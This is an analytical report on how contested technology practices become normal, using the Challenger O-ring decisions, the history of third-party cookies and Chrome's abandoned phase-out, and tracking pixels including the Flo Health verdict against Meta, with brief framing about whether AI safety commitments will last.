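# How invasive technology practices become normal, and what that predicts for AI safety norms

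## What it means for a technology practice to become normal

Some technology practices that people first objected to are now standard, and others have disappeared. People often have to judge which will happen while a contested practice is still spreading, for example when a regulator decides whether to step in or a buyer decides whether to refuse. People once saw the camera as a tool for snooping, and critics expected closed-circuit television (CCTV) to end privacy. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) point out in *Privacy Nicks* that most people now carry a camera and that CCTV covers ordinary street corners. Artificial intelligence also raises the reverse question. AI developers have published safety commitments, and companies have people check what AI systems do, but outsiders have to judge whether these practices will last once they become expensive.

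In this report, a practice is something companies or agencies do with a technology, described closely enough that an outsider could count how often they do it. Setting a third-party cookie qualifies, but "surveillance" is too vague to count. A third-party cookie is a small file that a company other than the site being visited stores in the browser, often to recognise the same browser on other sites. A norm is a shared expectation about what people or firms should or should not do, whether or not a law backs it. A default is what happens to a person, or in a product, when nobody makes a choice.

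Normalization is the process by which a contested practice becomes common, expected and no longer in need of defence. Entrenchment is the state in which those who would have to reverse a practice, or drop a norm, would now lose a lot by doing so. A practice can be entrenched without being normalized if firms depend on it but people still complain about it. Erosion is the weakening of a norm through breaches, exceptions or rewording, whether announced or not.

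The word "norm" can mean what people do or what they approve of. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, an article on how American courts judge police searches, combines these meanings by defining social norms as informal standards of conduct or widely accepted behaviours. Psychologists distinguish the two. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) call what most people do the descriptive norm and what people think ought to be done the injunctive norm.

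The researchers' first experiment shows that a behaviour can be common even in a society that strongly disapproves of it. They watched 139 people return to their cars in a hospital garage and find a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. When the researchers had littered the garage beforehand, 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when it was clean. Among people who had just seen a stranger drop a handbill, the figures were 54% and 6%. Someone who only counted handbills would have called littering normal in the setting where 54% of drivers littered. Earlier research had found strong social disapproval of littering, though nobody asked these drivers for their views.

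When people call a practice "normal", they may be judging both how common it is and how good it is, so asking them whether it is normal doesn't separate the two. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people online about 20 everyday quantities. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal. The average guess for daily television was four hours, but the "normal" amount was around three. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal figure fell between the average and the ideal. If the same holds for technology, a practice can come to seem more normal just by spreading, before anyone changes their mind about whether it is right.

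### Four measures of how normal a practice is

It is safer to look separately at the share of firms that follow the practice, the default setting, the legal status, and how much objection people express.

The share is the easiest to measure, though the result depends on the method. HTTP Archive, which crawls the web to record how pages are built, checked pages in 2025 against a catalogue of popular trackers and found at least one third-party tracker on about 75% of them. A longer catalogue could raise that figure but not lower it.

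A practice can be on by default in one product but not in another. Safari, Firefox and Brave restrict third-party cookies. Google announced that Chrome would block them, postponed the change several times and then, according to HTTP Archive (2025), kept its existing approach.

Legal status depends partly on the other three, even though it looks like the firmest of the four. American courts often decide whether a search was reasonable by asking what privacy people expect. If people get used to being watched, they expect less privacy, and the law then permits more watching. Hartzog and colleagues argue that privacy law in general has this weakness. Law can also change people's attitudes. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* gives the example of smoking, where early limits on where people could smoke changed attitudes and so made stricter limits possible.

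Expressed objection, in surveys, complaints, lawsuits or protests, is the hardest to interpret. It can fade because people come to approve of the practice. In *Normalizing Surveillance*, Selinger (2021) expects this where surveillance is widespread. Objection can also fade because people have given up, or stay low because they never noticed the practice.

These measures can differ because different groups control them. Firms choose their practices, product makers set defaults, legislators and courts make law, and the public objects, each at its own pace. Averaging the measures into one score would lose useful information. If most firms follow a practice that most people still object to, something other than approval is probably sustaining it, and the practice may be vulnerable if somebody gains the power to make it expensive.

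### The case record

The measures describe how far normalization has gone. Judging where it is heading also requires knowing the conditions around the practice. The case record therefore consists of six questions about each case, because cases can be compared fairly only if the questions are the same.

1. Default: what happens to a person who does nothing? A practice that applies to everyone who makes no choice can reach most users without any of them agreeing to it.

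2. Visibility: can those affected notice? Hartzog and colleagues use the term "privacy nicks" for small, frequent intrusions that carry little immediate risk. They argue that nicks rarely cause alarm or trigger legal protection, whereas a single large invasion often does. If people cannot see a practice, their silence says very little about whether they accept it.

3. Dependence: whose income or work relies on it, and since when? The date matters because people who have built a business or a job around a practice have a reason to defend it that they did not have at the start.

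4. Timing: was there a rule before wide deployment? Whether there should be one is disputed. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a case about a government employer reading its employees' text messages, the US Supreme Court warned that judges risk error if they rule too fully on a technology "before its role in society has become clear". The legal scholar Orin Kerr likewise thinks courts should generally wait until a technology and its uses have stabilised. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* replies that norms rarely settle for good, and that while courts wait, the companies selling the technology shape expectations through design and marketing. The caution about error is reasonable, but waiting also has an effect on the outcome.

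5. Enforcement: who can impose a cost without the firm's consent? A regulator with the power to fine qualifies. An advisory board that the firm can dissolve does not.

6. Retreat: after protest, did the firm or agency end the practice, or did it pause, rename or move it? Moving can be hard to spot. Cities have turned streetlight traffic cameras to watching protesters, an instance of what *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* calls surveillance creep: new monitoring arrives through equipment that people already take for granted.

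Each answer needs a date because answers change. A practice that nobody depends on and no rule forbids may have both an industry and a regulator ten years later.

### Normalization of deviance

So far the objectors have been outsiders, namely users, citizens and courts. A standard can also weaken inside an organisation while nobody outside is watching. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because no disaster has followed.

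The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to the joint's design. The designers had expected hot gas never to touch the rings. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. In 1979 the NASA engineer Leon Ray wrote, in a memo that a branch chief signed, that Thiokol's position on the design was "completely unacceptable". On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

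In December 1982 NASA managers accepted that they could not rely on the backup ring and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Three months later NASA waived the rule that required a backup. More erosion followed in February 1984. Engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA used that narrow margin to justify continuing to fly with erosion. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, although a newer model had predicted a maximum of 0.070. NASA imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until a problem is under control, and then waived it six times in a row.

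Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why this seemed reasonable to the people doing it. Some danger signals were mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that their fix had worked. Other signals looked weak because they arose in circumstances that nobody expected to recur, such as the record cold before a launch in January 1985. Damage that recurred often enough became routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle to a different known fault, compares the agency's record of past experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger deviation. The comparison is less independent of Vaughan's account than it appears, because she largely wrote the chapter containing it,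 according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

The reasoning was weak because a run of safe flights proves little. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If all launches carried the same risk *p*, the chance of 24 successes would be (1 − *p*)^24, which is below 5% only if *p* exceeds about 12%. So the record could not rule out a one-in-ten chance of disaster per launch. The launches were not all alike, either. The Presidential Commission found heat damage or leakage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but only three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above. On the night before Challenger launched with a joint temperature of 31°F, managers had compared only the damaged flights with one another, which hid the pattern.

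NASA had people whose job was to catch this. But senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for their information, so each review tended to ratify the last one. The internal safety office got its money and authority from the agency it was checking, so it would score badly on the enforcement question in the case record. The external panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Vaughan calls the result structural secrecy, meaning that everyone knew about the O-rings but the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was. Schedule pressure, tied to annual funding from Congress, made it even harder to halt for an ambiguous fault.

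Whether this counts as misconduct is contested. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival persuades the player that the risk has gone down. Vaughan began her research expecting to find broken rules, but she told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that the apparent violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board adds that a roulette player knows the gun may fire, whereas NASA's managers did not see their choice that way. Feynman seems right about the logic of the decisions, and Vaughan about how the people making them saw the risk, though her account fits NASA's managers better than some of the engineers. One Thiokol manager opened a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" and came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had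 fixed the seals.

Popular accounts of the normalisation of deviance tend to leave out that the rules themselves can change. Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, for instance, introduces an application of the idea to AI systems by describing organisations that get away with ignoring safety protocols. NASA followed its protocols and approved each flight through formal reviews, but the limits it applied in those reviews had shifted.

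Normalization of deviance differs from public acceptance. Public acceptance is what the people affected by a practice think of it, and surveys or complaints can track it. Normalization of deviance concerns what an organisation's own staff treat as meeting its standard, and outsiders may have no opinion because they don't know it is happening. No poll in 1985 would have detected that O-ring erosion had become accepted. Comparing current conduct with the original standard, ignoring all later revisions, would have shown the change. Erosion of 0.053 inches was comfortably safe by the 1984 limits, although the original design treated any erosion as a failure.

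## How third-party cookies became the browser default

NASA kept using its formal rules while its safety limits shifted, whereas browser makers did not follow the written standard for third-party cookies, which stayed strict. In 1997 the standard required browsers to refuse these cookies unless the user chose otherwise. Nearly thirty years later, Chrome, the most widely used browser, still accepts them by default.

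### How a third party recognises one visitor on many sites

A browser fetches a web page by sending a request to a server, which sends the page back. The underlying protocol, HTTP, keeps no record of earlier requests, so the server treats each request as though it came from a new visitor. That makes it hard to run an online shop, because the server loses track of what is in the customer's basket. Cookies solve this problem. The server sends a short piece of text with the page, and the browser stores it and returns it with every later request to that server. The text can be a customer number or anything else the server's owner chooses, and it doesn't have to include a name.

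Tracking becomes possible because most pages also include material from other companies' servers. Suppose a news site carries advertisements from an outside company.

1. The browser requests the news page, which contains an instruction to fetch an image from the advertising company.
2. The browser requests the image automatically. This request normally tells the company which site the person is on.
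3. The company returns the image with a cookie containing a number, say 8317.
4. The person later opens a recipe site that uses the same advertising company. The browser requests another image and sends 8317 back with the request.
5. The company adds the recipe site to its record for 8317, which already lists the news site.

The company now knows that one browser visited both sites, but not who was using it. It can learn the person's name if they gave it to a shop that passes it on. The outside material can be an advertisement or something else, such as an image too small to see. *Internet Jones and the Raiders of the Lost Trackers* (Lerner, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a CNN page that loads advertisements from DoubleClick and a "Like" button from Facebook, so both companies learn of the visit.

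### A standard that browser makers did not follow

Netscape introduced cookies in a test version of its Navigator browser in September 1994, at a customer's request. In December 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, formed a small group to standardise cookies. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the group, which included Lou Montulli, who had written Netscape's specification. Kristol had his own simpler design, but the group started from Netscape's because so many people already used Navigator.

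In February 1996 the group identified third-party cookies as a serious threat to privacy. Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, had worked out that a company could use them to build profiles of people's browsing. The other members barely knew that advertising networks existed. The group objected that someone who opens one site has no reason to expect a cookie from another and almost no way to avoid it. Under the draft, browsers were therefore not to accept or return an outside company's cookies when the browser made a request without first letting the user review its address. Browsers could offer a setting that allowed these cookies, as long as it was off by default.

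DoubleClick, an advertising network, had incorporated only a month earlier, and the group first discussed it in June. In August a critic complained that the rule would hurt web commerce. Harald Alvestrand, an IETF area director, replied that he could not see advertisers suffering much from being unable to track people. The draft was nearly finished by then, but the IETF's steering group wanted stricter wording, and approval and publication took another seven months, until the standard came out as RFC 2109 in February 1997. In the fourteen months since the group had started, Internet Explorer had become a serious competitor to Navigator, online shopping had begun to grow, and advertising networks had become common, many of them with businesses built on third-party cookies.

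Advertising networks protested at once. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick argued in March 1997 that turning third-party cookies off by default was much the same as banning them, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Yaron Goland of Microsoft added that small sites that depended on advertising might close. Supporters of the rule answered that networks could still deliver advertisements and would lose only the ability to choose them by tracking people. Merriman was probably right that almost everyone keeps the default, but this also counts against his position, because it means that almost nobody has chosen the cookies when they are left on.

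Dan Jaye proposed a compromise in which outside auditors would certify how a company used its cookies and each browser would accept or refuse those cookies according to its user's preferences. Advertisers came to support the idea as the threat of regulation grew, but it did not become part of the standard. By August 1997 participants were repeating the same arguments. Kristol took the privacy rule out so that the group could settle the technical questions, then put it back in February 1998 and was surprised that nobody objected. Participants had already heard that neither Netscape nor Microsoft would implement the standard, so opponents may have seen no need to keep arguing.

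The IETF cannot make anyone adopt its standards. Netscape and Microsoft were gatekeepers, firms whose products others had to go through, and both left third-party cookies on. The revised standard, RFC 2965, published in October 2000, kept essentially the same privacy rule, and the major browser makers largely ignored it too.

Kristol thought Netscape and Microsoft allowed third-party cookies by default for commercial reasons. Both companies gave their browsers away and sold server software to businesses that wanted targeted advertising. This is the opinion of a participant whose side lost. There was also a technical obstacle. RFC 2109 added new fields to cookies, and Navigator and Internet Explorer interpreted them differently, so a site that followed the standard could fail in one of the browsers. This helps explain why the companies did not adopt the standard as a whole, but it does not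 explain the default, because Netscape added a separate setting for refusing third-party cookies and could have shipped it switched on.

### What users' silence meant

When reporters asked Kristol in 1997 whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, he had to say no. Advertising networks insisted that their profiles were anonymous and that they had no plans to connect them to names. Then DoubleClick merged with Abacus Direct, which sold marketing databases. In January 2000 it emerged that DoubleClick had compiled profiles of 100,000 internet users without their knowledge and intended to sell them. The news made front pages and set off a federal investigation.

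The reaction had some effect. In June 2000 the Clinton administration banned cookies from federal websites unless there was a "compelling need", and the advertising industry set up a self-regulatory body to head off legislation. Microsoft released patches that gave users more control over cookies, but then backed off. None of this changed the default in the major browsers.

Users also largely kept the default. In 2001 the web measurement company WebSideStory found that users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in more than a billion page views. Kristol saw several possible explanations. People might not have known about cookies, or that companies could use them for tracking. They might have known and not minded, or given up because their browser offered no good way to choose. Or they might have trusted the companies to handle the data carefully, or the government to prevent misuse.

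Of these explanations, only not minding cookies amounts to plain acceptance. Trust is acceptance that depends on a condition most people cannot check, and the remaining explanations are not evidence of approval. Refusing cookies was also inconvenient, because most shopping sites needed them and some sites set so many that browser warnings made the sites almost unusable. The 1% figure does not distinguish third-party cookies from those that keep a shopping basket. It is better evidence for Merriman's point about defaults than for what the public wanted.

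### How far tracking spread

Nobody measured tracking systematically in the 1990s. Lerner and colleagues later reconstructed it from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages saved since 1996. Their software opened archived versions of the 500 most popular sites in Chrome and recorded which outside companies each page contacted. It also rebuilt the cookies those companies would have set from archived server messages.

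The earliest tracker in the study dates from 1996. In the early 2000s, about 5% of the 500 sites contacted at least five outside companies. By 2016 nearly 40% did, and Google Analytics, which measures a site's traffic, was on more than a third of popular sites. The share of popular sites with any tracker rose from under 5% in 1998 to at least 75% in 2016, according to The Jordan Times' *75 per cent of the world’s most popular websites track users* (2016), a news report on the study.

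Some sites blocked the archive from copying them, and it sometimes missed embedded material or saved it months apart from the page. Lerner and colleagues checked their results against data researchers had collected from live sites in 2011, 2013, 2015 and 2016, but had no such check for the 1990s. If the archive missed more in its early years, the growth would look steeper than it was. The cookie reconstruction was also rough, and in one test it matched Chrome's own behaviour for only 71% of requests. A rise from 5% to nearly 40% is probably too large for these problems alone to have caused, but the exact figures for early years are less reliable.

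The 2025 figures come from a different kind of study, HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025), which covers more than 16 million websites, most of them far less popular than the top 500. It found at least one tracker on about 75% of pages, and its *Privacy* chapter reports at least three on 39% of desktop pages. Google was present on 61% of pages and Facebook on at least 22%. Doubleclick.net, which Google now owns, was the most common source of third-party cookies, on 20% of desktop sites.

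The two 75% figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that tracking stopped growing in 2016. Lerner and colleagues looked for tracking behaviour on very popular sites, whereas the Almanac counts only companies in its catalogue. The choice of sites makes a large difference. In HTTP Archive's *Cookies* chapter, third parties set 78% of the cookies on the 1,000 most visited sites but just under half of those on the top 10 million.

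Comparisons between years are becoming harder even within the Almanac. The typical number of outside companies per page fell in 2025, which could mean that sites are tracking less or that they are hiding it better. HTTP Archive warns that some sites now disguise an outside company under their own web address or pass data to it from their own servers, where a crawler cannot see the transfer.

### Chrome's abandoned phase-out

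In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies, and said this could take up to two years, according to AOL's *Google prepares to phase out third-party cookies in Chrome* (2020). Safari and Firefox also came to restrict the cookies, but Chrome mattered most because of its share of web traffic, which was 66% by July 2025, compared with 15% for Safari and 4% for Firefox, in Cloudflare figures that PPC Land reported.

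Google planned to replace third-party cookies with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that would have moved profiling into the browser and limited what outside companies received. Topics would have worked out a person's broad interests and given advertisers a few of them, mixed with some random ones, without listing the sites the person had visited. Protected Audience would have run ad auctions on the person's own device.

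Google's plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome worried the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Publishers and advertising companies that compete with Google relied on these cookies to recognise people from one site to the next. According to its final decision on the case, the CMA (2025) feared that Google would take this ability away from its rivals and keep it for itself. The CMA also feared that Google would control the replacement tools, which could favour Google's own advertising business, and that Chrome users would have too little choice about how Google used their data.

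In February 2022 Google gave the CMA legally binding commitments to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the UK's data protection regulator in the design, avoid favouring its own advertising business, and limit its own use of data once the cookies were gone. The commitments governed how Google could remove the cookies but did not require it to remove them.

In December 2023, after the original two-year target had passed, Google was still announcing the "next step" towards phasing out third-party cookies. It issued another update to the plan in April 2024. On 22 July 2024 it abandoned the phase-out and proposed to ask every Chrome user whether to restrict the cookies. It dropped that proposal on 22 April 2025, so users who wanted to block third-party cookies would still have to find the existing setting.

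On 17 October 2025 the CMA released Google from its commitments. All fifteen organisations that responded to its consultation had objected, several of them because Google could change its mind again. The CMA replied that its concerns had depended on the plan to remove the cookies, that it had no evidence of a new plan, and that it could open another case if one appeared. This fits the legal test, which was whether the CMA's competition concerns still existed, but it means that those concerns ended because the tracking would continue.

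It is hard to establish how much the CMA contributed to Google's reversal. Its oversight gave rivals a formal way to object, and when it reviewed test results, it found that publishers earned materially less with the new tools than with cookies. But it never told Google to keep the cookies, and at least one respondent believed that Google still had a commercial reason to remove them. Protecting its own tracking therefore doesn't fully explain why Google kept third-party cookies. Its competitors also depended on them, and by 2022 competition law gave that dependence some protection.

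Google's explanation for ending the Privacy Sandbox is also incomplete. On the day the CMA released Google from its commitments, Google announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) that it would retire most of the tools, citing "their low levels of adoption" and feedback about their value. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) confirm in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* that adoption was low. They crawled the 10,000 most popular sites weekly from June 2025 to January 2026, accepting cookies where a site asked. Of 265 companies with permission to use the restricted tools, only 50 used any part of the Privacy Sandbox in the first week, and 41 in the last.

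But the crawl began two months after Google confirmed that the cookies would stay, when advertisers no longer needed a replacement. Earlier studies found Topics on 30–40% of sites during testing, compared with about 17% in January 2026. The samples differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, low adoption in late 2025 cannot show what advertisers would have done if they had expected to lose their cookies.

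By the end of 2026 the default had not changed. Google had scheduled the removal of the retired tools for July. In October, InternetUA's guide to Chrome's privacy settings, *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026), still listed blocking third-party cookies as something users could turn on. One privacy measure from the project, partitioned cookies, has spread. A browser stores these cookies separately for each site so that a third party cannot connect a user's visits to different sites. About half of the sites that Grib and colleagues visited used them, mostly alongside the old kind, which third parties still set on 70–75% of sites.

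### The case record for third-party cookies

1. Default: the major browsers accepted third-party cookies from the start. Safari and Firefox later changed, but in late 2026 Chrome still accepts them from anyone who does nothing.

2. Visibility: low. In the 1990s some people discovered the practice by opening the file where their browser stored cookies and finding companies whose sites they had never visited. Consent banners have since made cookies familiar, but the exchange with each outside company still happens out of sight.

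3. Dependence: almost none in 1994. Advertising networks depended on the cookies by early 1997, and by 2022 the CMA regarded them as a "fundamental building block" for the publishers and advertising companies that compete with Google.

4. Timing: the rule came two and a half years after Netscape introduced cookies but before tracking was widespread. A year after RFC 2109, fewer than 5% of the most popular sites had trackers, if the archive is roughly right. Even an early rule can fail when the companies it applies to are free to ignore it.

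5. Enforcement: the IETF had no power to penalise browser makers. The CMA could bind Google, but only to protect competition. A 1995 European Union directive required informed consent for collecting personal data, and Kristol thought it made third-party cookies unlawful there, yet browser makers kept the same default.

6. Retreat: the browser makers did not withdraw the practice after the protests of 1997 or the DoubleClick affair of 2000. Google promised to end it in Chrome in 2020, replaced that promise with a plan for a user prompt in July 2024, and dropped the prompt in April 2025.

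## How tracking pixels spread without being seen

Outside companies can set and read their cookies through an invisible image. Richard Smith, in *The Web Bug FAQ* (1999), called such images web bugs and explained that companies put them on web pages and in emails to monitor who was reading. Most were a single pixel, and Smith wrote that they were invisible "to hide the fact that monitoring is taking place".

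### What one request carries

Smith found two web bugs on the home page of Quicken, a personal finance brand. One reported to DoubleClick and the other to MatchLogic, another advertising company. When someone opened the page, the browser requested a one-pixel image from MatchLogic's server. The image itself was of no use to anyone. MatchLogic wanted the request, because it gave the company:

- the IP address of the computer, which is its number on the internet
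- the address of the page the person was on
- the address of the image
- the time
- the type of browser
- the value of any cookie that MatchLogic had set earlier.

Browsers send the same information for every image, so a web bug needs no special software and gives the user no sign that it is there. This also makes it hard to filter out. In 1999, designers used invisible images to space out their pages, and Smith knew of no reliable way to remove the web bugs without also removing the spacers.

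The image's address is the most flexible part of the request, because whoever builds the page can add information to it. The MatchLogic address on Quicken's page included an event name, "reghome", a group name, "register", and a date and time accurate to the second. A shop could report a purchase the same way.

The sender of an email knows the recipient's address and can include it in the image's URL, so the request for the image shows who opened the message and when. Smith listed Barnes and Noble, eToys and Microsoft among the companies that had used web bugs in email marketing. Spammers used them to count readers and to drop recipients who never opened the messages. Web bugs could also link an email address to a cookie, which let an advertising network that had known a browser only by a number recognise its owner on later visits to websites. This undercut the networks' assurances that their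 profiles were anonymous.

Many of today's pixels are scripts, short programs that the browser downloads and runs. A script also reports by sending a request to an outside server, but it can send a separate report when someone presses a button or submits a form. The Meta Pixel, which Facebook's owner Meta offers to advertisers, works this way.

### From "web bug" to "pixel"

The term "web bug" suggests a hidden microphone. The advertising industry preferred "clear GIF", after a common image format. Smith called that term "more sanitized". In October 2001 the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry association, announced it was developing standards for its members' use of "web beacons". Meta now uses what it calls a "pixel", the ordinary word for a dot on a screen, to help sell advertising.

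The industry already had its mild name in 1999, when Smith expected most people to be troubled to learn that an outsider could track when they read their email. "Pixel" was also in use by then, since it appears in the DoubleClick address that Smith copied from Quicken's page. These dates don't fit well with the idea that the name became milder as people got used to the practice. The companies' choice of words shows how they wanted people to see the practice, and perhaps that they expected objections.

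The industry's word for a practice would be stronger evidence of normalization if critics or people with no stake in the practice used it too. But people can adopt the word without changing their opinion. One lawsuit against Meta is called *In re Meta Pixel Healthcare Litigation*, and the plaintiffs plainly do not accept what the pixel does. A milder name may help a practice spread by making it less noticeable in a privacy policy, but tracking the use of that name adds little to a count of how many sites follow the practice as a measure of normalization.

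### How many sites used them

The developers of Bugnosis, an Internet Explorer add-on that detected web bugs, made an early count of them. They started from two lists of sites that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had chosen for a privacy study in 2000. Of these, 84 popular sites and 298 randomly chosen consumer sites were still suitable. Their software analysed an average of about 90 pages per site.

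The software could not detect a designer's reason for including an image, so the developers used a stricter definition than Smith's. An image counted if it covered no more than seven square pixels, came from a third party, had a cookie attached and appeared only once on the page. The last two conditions were meant to exclude spacers. A list of 29 known address patterns could override the rule, but it accounted for only 5% of the web bugs found.

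By this definition, 58% of the popular sites and 36% of the random ones had web bugs. The developers read the privacy policies of 48 popular sites with web bugs, and 14 did not mention third-party content. The true share of sites that tracked visitors was probably higher, because the count left out visible images and other ways of tracking.

The company Cyveillance used a looser definition of web bugs and examined pages from more than a million sites. It found that a random page was almost five times as likely to contain a web bug in 2001 as in 1998. Growth at that rate helps explain why the Bugnosis result differs from that of the web archive study by Lerner and colleagues, which found trackers on under 5% of popular sites in 1998.

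In 2025 HTTP Archive found the Meta Pixel, which it lists under its older name, Facebook Pixel, on 16% of websites. Among tracking technologies, only Google Analytics was more common, at 53%. The 16% figure covers one company's product across millions of mostly small sites, so comparing it with the 58% wouldn't show a decline.

Meta has also adapted the pixel to browsers that restrict third-party cookies. Advertisers can let it store a first-party cookie, which belongs to the site the person is visiting and which browsers generally accept even when they block third-party cookies. HTTP Archive found Meta's first-party cookie on 14% of pages. The stricter defaults in Safari and Firefox therefore made tracking harder but did not remove the pixel.

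### Flo Health

Much of the data a pixel sends is trivial, such as a visit to a shop, but the same technique can reveal a pregnancy. A lawsuit by users of Flo, an app for tracking periods, ovulation and pregnancy, produced an unusually detailed public account of what one company sent to another.

The case concerned code in Flo's app rather than a pixel on a website. Flo's developers had built in a software development kit (SDK) from Meta, which is a package of ready-made code. Like a pixel, it sent Meta reports of what people did inside another company's product, with identifiers attached.

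During the period the lawsuit covers, November 2016 to February 2019, new users had to complete a survey before they could use Flo. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) describes what happened to their answers, based largely on tests by Serge Egelman, a computer scientist who testified for the users. If a woman chose "I want to get pregnant" and tapped "Next", Flo's code recorded an event named "R_CHOOSE_GOAL" with the value "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT". It then called Meta's code, which sent the event name and value to Meta's servers. Meta's code added device and advertising identifiers so that Meta could match the answer to a Facebook profile, and it collected these identifiers even from women who had no profile.

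Meta received some answers in less detail than users had given. When the app asked for the date of a woman's last period, Meta learned only whether she knew it. But at the end of the survey, Flo calculated where she was in her cycle, and Meta received the result, such as day 16 with a label indicating that her fertile days had passed. Anyone with the cycle day and the date of the message could work out roughly when her last period had begun.

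Flo had told users it would keep their health information confidential. On 22 February 2019, *The Wall Street Journal* published an article that became part of the later court case. Flo stopped sharing the data in early 2019 and settled with the FTC in 2021, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. The settlement required Flo, but not the companies that had received the data, to tell customers about the earlier sharing and to get their permission before sharing health information again.

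The users' lawsuit did name those companies. Erica Frasco sued Flo in January 2021, and by September the combined case included Meta, Google and the analytics company Flurry as defendants. The claim against Meta that went to trial relied on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law meant to stop people from secretly recording telephone calls. Section 632 of the act forbids recording a confidential communication without consent. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* (2025) explains that the law carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation and that lawyers began using it against online trackers only around 2021.

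Meta argued that it had not eavesdropped, because Flo recorded the answers itself and then separately sent non-sensitive data to Meta. It also argued that users had consented through its broad privacy terms. On 1 August 2025 the jury rejected both arguments after about three hours. This was the first major privacy verdict against a big technology company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Illegally Recorded Women's Menstrual Data, Jury Finds* (2025).

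In September 2025 Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta disclosed that it was preparing to appeal, as Grande (2025) reported in *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*. According to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in Meta's quarterly accounts, the users want $5,000 for each member of the California class, which they say includes up to about 1.6 million people, for a total of up to about $8 billion. A year after the verdict, it was still uncertain whether Meta would have to pay. Dinzeo and Swift (2026) put the possible bill at $6 billion in *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*.

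The other defendants settled for a total of $59.5 million, less than 1% of what the users want from Meta. Google agreed to pay $48 million, Flo $8 million and Flurry $3.5 million, and none of them admitted wrongdoing, according to the court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements*. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that Donato said on 29 October 2026 he would approve the payments.

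### Hospital sites and other pixel cases

The verdict did not settle whether pixels are lawful elsewhere. Patients have sued Meta over its pixel on the websites of hospitals and other healthcare providers. Meta lists their case among several about data from other companies' sites and apps. It reports that judges have granted some of its requests to dismiss these cases and rejected others in whole or in part. It also reports regulatory investigations into its business tools in the United States and Europe.

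In March 2026 a federal judge refused to let people who had used tax-filing sites sue Meta as a class. Such a ruling can matter as much as the law itself, because a single $5,000 claim would hardly cover the cost of years of litigation against Meta, while a class of 1.6 million people could make it liable for billions of dollars.

California's law has also produced conflicting results. In 2025 a federal judge rejected a Section 631 claim that the insurer Prudential had captured medical details from a web form. That section requires proof that the data was read, and the judge found that the company could not have "read" it while it was being recorded. Flo's users won under Section 632, which covers recording, after the judge in their case had declined to certify a class for their Section 631 claim.

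### Why liability took so long

Smith described web bugs publicly almost 26 years before the verdict against Meta, and more than 21 years before Flo's settlement with the FTC. The lack of a federal law restricting the commercial collection of browsing records in the early 2000s explains only part of the delay, because California's wiretap law was already more than thirty years old when Smith wrote. Lawyers had not yet applied the California law to trackers, and the Prudential ruling suggests that an earlier attempt could well have failed.

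Linda Wang, a privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that the Flo users' story was also particularly sympathetic to a jury because it involved data about menstruation and fertility. Many other lawsuits under the same law concern shopping sites, and companies often settle them to avoid the cost of a trial.

Being invisible also seems to have helped web bugs spread, although the practice was never secret. From 1999 anyone could read about how they worked, and a person with some technical skill could find one in a page's code. But most people affected by a particular web bug would not have known about it, so they had no reason to complain to the company or see a lawyer.

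The Flo defendants argued that the time limit for suing began when the *Wall Street Journal* published its article. When Donato certified the class, he observed that they had made no effort to show that a meaningful portion of the users might have seen the coverage. Meta dropped the argument during the trial.

Smith's general description had not produced a change, but the article was followed by one. The period covered by the lawsuit ends six days after the article appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the article made Flo stop, but a report that names one app gives its users, its competitors and regulators a company to hold responsible. The first lawsuit came less than two years after the article.

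Predictions of when a hidden practice will provoke a backlash are therefore better counted from the date when affected people can find out that it happened to them than from the date when experts first describe it. The 26 years may understate the usual delay, because researchers can measure it only for practices that somebody eventually exposed.

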